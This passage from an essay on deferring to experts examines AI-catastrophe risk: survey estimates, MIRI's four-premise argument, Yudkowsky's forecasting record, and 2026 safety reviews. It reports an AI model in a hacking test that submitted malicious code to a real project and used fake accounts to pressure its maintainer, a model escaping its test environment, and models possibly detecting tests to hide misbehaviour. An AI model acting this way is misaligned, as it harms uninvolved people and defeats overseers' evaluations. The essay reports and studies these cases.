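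This weakens the demand for an explanation of the experts' error. If a critic asks Nora to explain the philosophers' error, she probably can't do it well, and it shouldn't change the critic's mind much if she did. It would also be odd to think better of a second amateur who made the same argument but added a confident story about academic hiring.

But this shouldn't reassure Nora much. The doubts about her ability to diagnose a profession's error resemble the doubts about her ability to judge a disputed philosophical premise, and dropping the demand that she explain the error doesn't make her argument any stronger. She would do better to look for evidence that depends less on her own skill, such as a computer-checked proof of a mathematical claim or a forecast that comes true. She has no such evidence about free will, but she could go through the argument with a compatibilist. In the first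 two experiments, a single printed argument persuaded fewer than half of the people who needed persuading, whereas in the groups of Swiss students everyone could ask questions and answer objections. If her argument has a flaw she can understand, a discussion like that is probably her best chance of finding it.

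## What AI experts believe about catastrophe

Nora learned what philosophers think about free will from one survey, but someone who finds an argument for AI catastrophe convincing has many surveys to consult, and their results seem to differ widely. For the worst outcomes, the median probability estimate (the middle one when all are put in order) ranges from less than 1% to 25%. Much of the difference is because researchers asked different people about different disasters.

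### The newest forecasts

The most recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports forecasts that a panel gave in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. This threshold is low for a catastrophe, since a single airliner crash caused by faulty AI could meet it. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

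The largest disaster the panel considered was AI causing more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. It gave no estimate for extinction. The median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Someone who adopted these numbers and thought the two scenarios equally likely, with nothing in between, would arrive at 6%.

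Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* summarises an earlier forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. Superforecasters gave 2.1% and 0.38%.

People who lead work on AI safety are much more worried. In February 2026, before a conference on existential risk, 59 of them estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment (people surviving but losing control of their future) before 2100. The median was 25%, the middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the extremes were 5% and 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The organisers had invited people who already worked on these risks, so high estimates are unsurprising.

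The results of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, depend heavily on how it defined a catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the word covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. Even with practical safeguards, five stayed above 10%, including weapons, inequality and environmental harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. Someone reading that opening might not realise that a financial loss of more than $100 billion, with no deaths, would also have counted.

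### The 2023 survey and its critics

The best-known figure comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. In one version of a question, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some of them gave very large numbers.

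Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them reflected the outlook of people already worried about extinction, and some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist organisations, which treat AI as a major threat to humanity.

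Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers many of these complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so sceptics didn't leave in large numbers when extinction came up. Grace also checked the answers of people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, so worried activists can't have produced the result.

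That is a good reply to the charge of bias, but if people who have hardly considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not reflect much expertise. The published paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Their answers also depended on the wording. A randomly chosen group gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Others gave 5% for AI advances causing that outcome in any way, though this broader possibility must be at least as likely. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent and that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much for disempowerment.

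AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in reply to a question in AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The 2023 answers are now three years old, which is a long time in this field.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024, their team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers and asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, and 4.0% were about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act as people want. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and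 lost jobs (7.1%) were more common. 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI as a whole at least balanced the risks.

The survey's response rate was low. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts, whose own survey had a 15% response rate, puts it at 4%, counting only the people whose answers were analysed.

These results are compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. A researcher can think either outcome is 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment would be an enormous risk, and people who fully believed in it would probably have mentioned it more often. Some of those who answered 5% in 2023 may not have taken the number very seriously.

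### Whether sceptical experts have met the argument

An outsider might discount experts' doubts about an AI catastrophe on the grounds that the doubters have never heard the argument for expecting one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for this. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and about 10% responded. About two-thirds of the final sample of 111 were academics, and smaller numbers worked in industry and AI safety.

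The experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so roughly a fifth or more must have agreed with both statements.

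Field also asked how well people knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of experts had heard of it, but the detailed results show that this is a mistake. The 21% are the experts who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more, since the 63% includes anyone who had only heard of it.

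Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. For example, Field found that 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it.

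The evidence for that suggestion is weak. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of that may come from safety researchers who learned the vocabulary because they were already worried. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although most of the sample was unfamiliar with the term, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs.

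Field then gave each participant a short passage to read. One, by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, explained why advanced AI might be hard to align with human aims. Another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, Russell's passage might have changed some minds. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The test was also weak because participants read for only a few minutes.

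Some sceptics have certainly encountered the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked on the disagreement together, but neither changed its estimate much. Their estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. A good part of their disagreement was therefore about timing.

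An outsider therefore can't attribute all expert doubt to ignorance of the argument. Many machine-learning researchers have probably never examined it closely, so their doubts are weaker evidence against it. The sceptical forecasters had heard the case from people who believed it, so their rejection should count for more, provided they are good judges of such questions.

### Who the experts are

It isn't obvious that superforecasters are the right experts to trust about AI catastrophe. They have track records, which outsiders can rarely get for other experts, but those records come from questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

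Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but most don't study what would happen if a system became more capable than the people in charge of it. Safety researchers do, but many of them, like the believers who become philosophers of religion, chose their subject because they were already convinced of the danger. Field's participants rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. What experts believe about catastrophe therefore depends largely on which of these groups count as experts.

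The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes experts from several fields. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier survey of the same panel, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks. An economist may be a good judge of how firms and governments would respond to a dangerous AI, but has no special knowledge of whether engineers could control it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the experts expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did. This matters because the panel's estimate of the probability of a disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid.

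Employees of the leading AI companies have evidence that the other groups don't, because they can test models that the public has never used. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, after speaking to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

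Other insiders had spoken publicly two months earlier. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." CBS News (2026) reported that another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

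None of this is a survey. Two dozen anonymous sources are a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and frightened employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. A model can also be too dangerous to release because it would help hackers, even if it doesn't threaten human survival. Still, employees usually have a financial interest in believing their company's products are safe, which makes their doubts more credible. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel before July 2026, when news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The panel might answer differently today.

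### What counts as dissent

The main estimates for the largest disasters are as follows.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years, by 2100 | 10% |
| The same experts, if progress is slow | The same | 2% |
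| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI experts in the earlier tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the earlier tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

AI experts have no consensus on the probability of catastrophe. Someone who estimates a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment can cite a group of knowledgeable people whose median estimate agrees, and so can someone who estimates 25%.

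A person who thinks catastrophe is almost certain is a dissenter by any of these standards, since even among the safety leaders only 9 of 59 put the chance at 70% or more. Someone who puts it at 50% is in line with roughly a quarter of the safety leaders, but far above the typical machine-learning researcher and further still above the typical superforecaster, so whether she counts as a dissenter depends on whom she regards as the experts.

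It is less clear whether very low estimates count as disagreement with experts. Field cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, as believing that the risk is effectively zero. That is well below the median of every group in the table, but it isn't far from the sceptical superforecasters' 0.12%, and a median of 5% among AI researchers is compatible with many much lower answers. Saying that AI researchers needn't be concerned about catastrophe at all is a stronger disagreement, since 77% of Field's sample thought they should be. Anyone who is sure that AI won't cause even 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 also disagrees with both the median expert and the median superforecaster.

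Wanting to slow AI down is no longer a fringe position among the people who build it. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. An outsider who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and wants a slowdown for that reason is therefore not contradicting expert opinion on either point.

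## The two views applied to arguments for AI catastrophe

Owen, an accountant, reads *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and comes away 95% sure that AI will cause human extinction. His sister Hannah reads the same book and puts the chance at one in a thousand. The median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, which is far from both figures, and neither Owen nor Hannah can say why the researchers would be wrong.

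### The argument in four premises

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. A month before the book came out, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, made the case more briefly. Yudkowsky and Soares were among those colleagues. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. Companies will build AI far more capable than people.
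2. Such an AI will persistently pursue goals.
3. Nobody can yet reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
4. A far more capable AI with the wrong goals could disempower people or kill them.

People can check some of the claims in arguments for AI catastrophe. In three days, the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch to play better than any human, without studying human games. That is evidence that AI needn't stop at human level in a particular skill, though extending the point to every skill takes some judgement.

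MIRI illustrates goal pursuit with the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. An AI able to finish a large engineering project would need similar persistence. It would then resist attempts to switch it off or change its goal, as it would any other obstacle. Researchers can watch for such resistance in current systems.

The premise about giving AI the right goals is harder to check. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting a neural network until it behaves as they want, not by writing goals into it, and they can't yet look inside to see what goals it has. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured leaving more descendants but produced people who like sugar and fat and invented junk food. Researchers can test how models behave, but a model may do well in tests only because it has learned what its testers want to see.

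Nobody can safely test whether a far more capable AI would overpower people. MIRI also thinks many problems won't appear until AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the first try. Anyone who accepts or rejects the whole argument is therefore relying on judgement about systems that don't exist yet.

MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%", but only if governments don't respond aggressively soon. If Owen thinks there is an even chance of a response that works, his overall figure should be nearer 50% than 95%, even if he trusts MIRI completely. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

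### Explaining why other experts are calmer

MIRI appeals to expert opinion as well as to its argument. It points out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists, signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But people can sign that statement without thinking extinction likely. Hinton once suggested a 10% chance within 20 years, and another time put the risk at more than 50%.

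MIRI also explains what it sees as some of the experts' mistakes. The first AIs that try to deceive their testers do it badly, so observers conclude too early that AI deception is harmless. Other observers notice that chatbots don't seem to have goals and that they are bad at long projects, but don't see that the two are connected.

These explanations come from the disputed argument itself, like Ruth's explanation of why Sam said ten cents. They might be right, but a sceptic can offer the same kind of explanation, that people who see a program do something skilfully tend to imagine that it wants something. MIRI's complaint that AI companies and researchers aren't taking the problem seriously helps Owen even less, because if the danger is small, they may be taking it as seriously as it deserves.

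Yudkowsky has another explanation that doesn't assume the danger is real. He argued in 2017 that there would never be a "fire alarm" for advanced AI, an event after which everybody would know it was acceptable to look worried. Without one, researchers see that their colleagues are calm and stay calm themselves. This might well explain why worried researchers say little in public, but it explains less well why researchers' median estimate is only 5% in a survey, where no colleague is watching.

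### Demoting the AI researchers

In the 2017 discussion of Lewis's essay, the reader who rejected supervaluationism used AI as another example. He had heard many AI researchers argue against the risk and found a lot of their arguments very weak. Being modest would mean moving further towards their view than their arguments justified, so he proposed to stop counting them as his peers on this subject. He added that experts had made large mistakes before, and gave the example of nineteenth-century philosophers, nearly all the cleverest of whom believed in idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental.

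Lewis answered that it was hard to say how much expertise AI researchers have about AI risk. Still, he was happy to move towards the views of the sceptical ones even if their arguments didn't seem to justify it, because in comparable cases people do better by following experts than non-experts. Listing experts' mistakes afterwards doesn't help anyone spot the next one. Lewis would have made an exception for effective altruists if they had a history of outperforming experts in the experts' own fields, but he didn't see one.

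The reader was right that weak arguments can show someone hasn't thought hard about a subject. Field's later survey suggests many AI researchers hadn't studied the case for catastrophe closely. But people who haven't studied an argument usually give poor answers to it whether or not good answers exist. So the researchers' weak replies don't give Owen strong evidence that the argument is sound.

Another participant doubted that there was much expert error to explain. This person read a 2017 survey as suggesting that AI researchers and effective altruists gave fairly similar probabilities for claims about AI's future, but that the researchers were more inclined to think people could ignore a risk below about 10%. If so, the reader would be demoting the researchers for a disagreement that was mostly about what to do. Owen's estimate of 95% is a real disagreement about the facts, but someone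 whose estimate is 10% should check what the experts deny before looking for their mistake.

### Whether a strong theory makes track records irrelevant

Some of Yudkowsky's readers made a bolder claim in 2021, after he published a long debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In the debate, Yudkowsky defended his expectations about AI by appealing to a deep theory of what it takes to solve hard problems. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance.

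One reader compared Yudkowsky's theory to thermodynamics, which sets a maximum efficiency for engines that run on heat. If an inventor showed her an engine that seemed to beat the maximum, she would look for a hidden energy source rather than doubt the theory. Another reader wrote that for some theories the first-order case is so strong that it "more or less screens off meta-level objections", including Ngo's complaint about predictions. On this view, Ngo had to find the flaw in Yudkowsky's reasoning and couldn't just ask about the theory's record.

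Weatherson considered whether a judgement makes the evidence behind it irrelevant. The claim here is the reverse, that good enough evidence makes facts about the person judging it irrelevant. This is plausible for a proof checked line by line. Thermodynamics is a less helpful comparison because it has the record that Ngo was asking for. Scientists are so sure of it partly because engines have worked as it predicts for well over a century.

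Ngo replied that readers who didn't ask for predictions would have to accept many other grand theories, such as ones that link advanced AI to capitalism or to symbolic logic. These theories are flexible enough to fit almost any outcome, so their supporters have to say in advance what the theories rule out. He agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but asked what outside observers should believe if they don't have time to examine those intuitions properly.

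A reader who defended Yudkowsky admitted that a crackpot would reason the same way. He still recommended that people trust their intuitions if they have a record like Yudkowsky's and feel that they understand something others don't. This makes the record important again, because Owen has no such record, and if he relies on Yudkowsky's, he needs to know how good it is.

### Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's probabilities more weight than those of any other clever person who has spent a long time on AI risk. Yudkowsky had recently begun to express the view that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were giving this too much weight because of who had said it. He listed several earlier predictions:

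- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers making a breakthrough in a basement with little computing power. Soon afterwards, he suggested, world output might grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> in not much more than a week. AI progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data.
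- By the early 2010s he gave extinction a probability of around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the arguments at the time had important gaps, partly because they assumed a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, which many researchers no longer expect.

Garfinkel described these examples as cherry-picked and said that a full list would look better. He later conceded that he hadn't properly weighed them against Yudkowsky's originality and long study of the subject, so his own advice about deference needed more support. But he still thought they revealed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

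Ngo objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records had mostly made no big claims. Over the previous decade, effective altruists had also moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views, which Ngo considered better evidence about him than anything on Garfinkel's list. He thought people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Ngo also worried that judging people by such lists penalizes those who report their own impressions and rewards those who report what they believe after deferring to others. If everyone did the latter, people would end up deferring to others who were themselves deferring.

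Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker but said this didn't make his probabilities reliable. By 2022 most people in their community already took the risk seriously, and they needed to know whether it was nearer 5% or 99%. Garfinkel seems right, since someone can be the first to notice a danger and still be a poor judge of its size. Ngo himself didn't recommend adopting Yudkowsky's numbers.

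A steadfast writer would say that none of this matters to Owen, because he relies on the argument, not on Yudkowsky. But if Garfinkel is right about the early 2010s, earlier versions of this argument convinced intelligent people before others noticed their gaps. Owen should take that into account when he estimates how often a faulty argument of this kind would convince him.

### What it takes to reach 95% or 0.1%

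Suppose Owen starts from an expert figure of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If the argument is worth 9 to 1, like Nora's, his odds become 9 to 19 and his credence 32%. To reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, he needs an argument worth 361 to 1 (19 × 19). If he would find a sound argument of this kind compelling 90% of the time, he must find faulty ones compelling only about once in 400 times for the argument to be that strong.

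Hannah's figure of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. To get there from 1 to 19, she needs reasons worth about 53 to 1 against catastrophe. This is easier than Owen's task but still demanding. If good reassurances would convince her 90% of the time, bad ones must convince her less than 2% of the time.

The results depend heavily on which experts' figures we start from. The other figures in this table are roughly those of superforecasters and of AI safety leaders, who answered somewhat different questions.

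| Experts' figure | After an argument worth 9 to 1 | Needed to reach 95% | Needed to fall to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3% | About 5,000 to 1 | About 4 to 1 |
| 5% | 32% | 361 to 1 | About 53 to 1 |
| 25% | 75% | 57 to 1 | 333 to 1 |

Owen can also test his figure against the four premises. If he relies on this argument alone, the probability of the conclusion is the probability of the first premise, times that of the second if the first is true, and so on. For the product to reach 95%, he needs to be nearly 99% sure of each premise on average. At 80% for each, he would get only 41%. Hannah gets 0.1% only if she gives each premise less than 18% on average, which is hard to defend when companies are openly trying to make the first one true. Her result would also be a minimum, since AI could cause a catastrophe in ways this argument doesn't cover, such as by helping someone make a biological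 weapon.

All these calculations count the argument twice if the experts have already taken it into account. Suppose AI researchers would have said 1% if they had never heard the argument, and moved to 5% because of it. They then treat it as worth about 5 to 1. If Owen thinks it is worth 9 to 1, he should apply that to their original 1%, which takes him to 8%, rather than to their 5%, which takes him to 32%. The researchers as a group have probably taken the argument partly into account, because some of them know it well and others have hardly met it. Hannah has the same problem, since the 5% may already reflect the usual reasons for thinking AI safe.

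### Confident dismissal

Very low estimates are common in ordinary conversation, and people who give them are rarely asked to explain why so many experts are worried. A commenter on *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of 2035 at "much less than 1 in 10,000". AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. Even if experts gave it only a 10% chance, the commenter would need evidence strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of more than 1,100. The commenter does cite expert opinion, saying that most AI experts seem to disagree with most effective altruists, but experts can reject a high estimate without accepting one as low as 0.01%.

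Instead of starting from the experts' 5%, Hannah might start from the fact that no technology has wiped out humanity so far. That is reasonable, but no past technology has been more intelligent than its makers, so it isn't clear how much the record shows about AI. If Hannah may replace the experts' figure with her own starting point, Owen may too, and then neither can claim the experts' support.

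Some people who dismiss the risk do have an error theory. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) discusses the technology critic Paris Marx, who has called AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes companies' products look powerful and distracts from more ordinary harms. Companies do profit when their products seem powerful, so this could explain some of what their executives say. It doesn't explain why MIRI warns of catastrophe, since MIRI sells no AI and wants governments to stop companies from building it, or why Soares hasn't added to his retirement savings in a decade.

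Wennerberg presumes that the worried researchers are sincere, but finds them oddly calm. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, for instance, wrote in a long and carefully qualified post that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally. Wennerberg suspects that such people secretly enjoy the idea of an apocalypse. Some of them may, but Wennerberg doesn't claim to have evaluated their predictions. People can enjoy imagining a disaster that is really coming, so Hannah would still need reasons to think the researchers are wrong.

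### A test that went wrong

Owen and Hannah may never settle their argument about motives, but they also disagree about how AI systems behave, which researchers can study. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

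In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The most innocent explanation is that the model thought everyone involved was part of the simulation. In its first account, in August, UK AISI couldn't yet say how far this was true. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the exercise in a simulation and studied the model's reasoning (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially bad in Mythos 5, but models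 from other companies behaved similarly.

These findings bear mainly on the premises about AI pursuing goals and about giving it the right ones. A capable model pursued its task in a way nobody wanted, and its training hadn't prevented this. If Hannah's 0.1% depends on believing that AI is a tool that does only what people intend, she should raise that estimate. But AISI had given the model its goal, and the exercise was about hacking. The incident doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim of its own, let alone that such a model could overpower humanity.

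Other tests have gone better. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Owen should count this in the models' favour, just as Hannah should count the July incident against them.

### A second opinion on Anthropic's safety claims

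A month after the incident, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from the company's own models. Its case depends on a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone having noticed. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

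METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, then checked this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was probably low. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

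The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove passages, but removed nothing.

The review gives Owen good reason to think that the models of July 2026 weren't about to kill everyone. It is much less reassuring about later models. The risk is low mainly because current models have limited capabilities, and that may not last, since companies are trying to make them more capable. Hannah could reply that safety methods will improve too. The review doesn't justify either of them in holding a confident view about superhuman AI, but they should be able to agree that current safety methods haven't ruled out misalignment.

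### When shared evidence narrows a disagreement

A single incident should change Owen's and Hannah's minds only slightly. Suppose they agree that the July result was twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Owen's probability of catastrophe should rise from 95% to 97%, and Hannah's from 0.1% to 0.2%, so they would still disagree almost completely.

Independent results can add up, though. Ten results of that strength, all pointing the same way, change the odds by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Hannah's probability of catastrophe rises to 51% if they all point towards it, and Owen's falls to 2% if they all point away from it. In the second case their disagreement almost disappears, without either having to explain how the other went wrong.

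This works only if they agree on how to interpret each result. When AISI repeated the exercise, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because the newer models are better trained or because they more often detect that they are being tested. Hannah could take the drop as evidence that developers are solving the problem, and Owen could take it as evidence that models are learning to hide it.

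They could avoid some of this by saying before a test how likely their view makes each result, which is close to what Ngo asked of Yudkowsky. A failed test can raise Owen's confidence only if a pass would have lowered it. He may reasonably treat a failure as much stronger evidence than a pass, but only if models usually pass such tests whether or not he is right. If he expects dangerous models to fail most of the time, he has to treat a pass as serious evidence against his view.

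They also need to see the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much more access in a later investigation of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of what METR saw also had several plausible interpretations.

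METR's published conclusion is therefore mostly expert testimony for Owen and Hannah, who can decide whether to trust it but can't check it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement of this kind. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and when a model does well on a company's tests, they can't easily tell whether training has merely taught it to pass them. If companies published more of what they know, outsiders would have less need to decide whose judgement to trust.

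Owen can also use published evidence to give a simple explanation of why some older expert opinions are mistaken. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list the incidents since their book came out, including OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and attacked other companies. They have an obvious interest in choosing alarming examples, but anyone who answered a survey before the summer of 2026 hadn't seen the most serious of these events. Owen can confirm this from the dates, but he can use this explanation only until experts who have studied the incidents answer a new survey.
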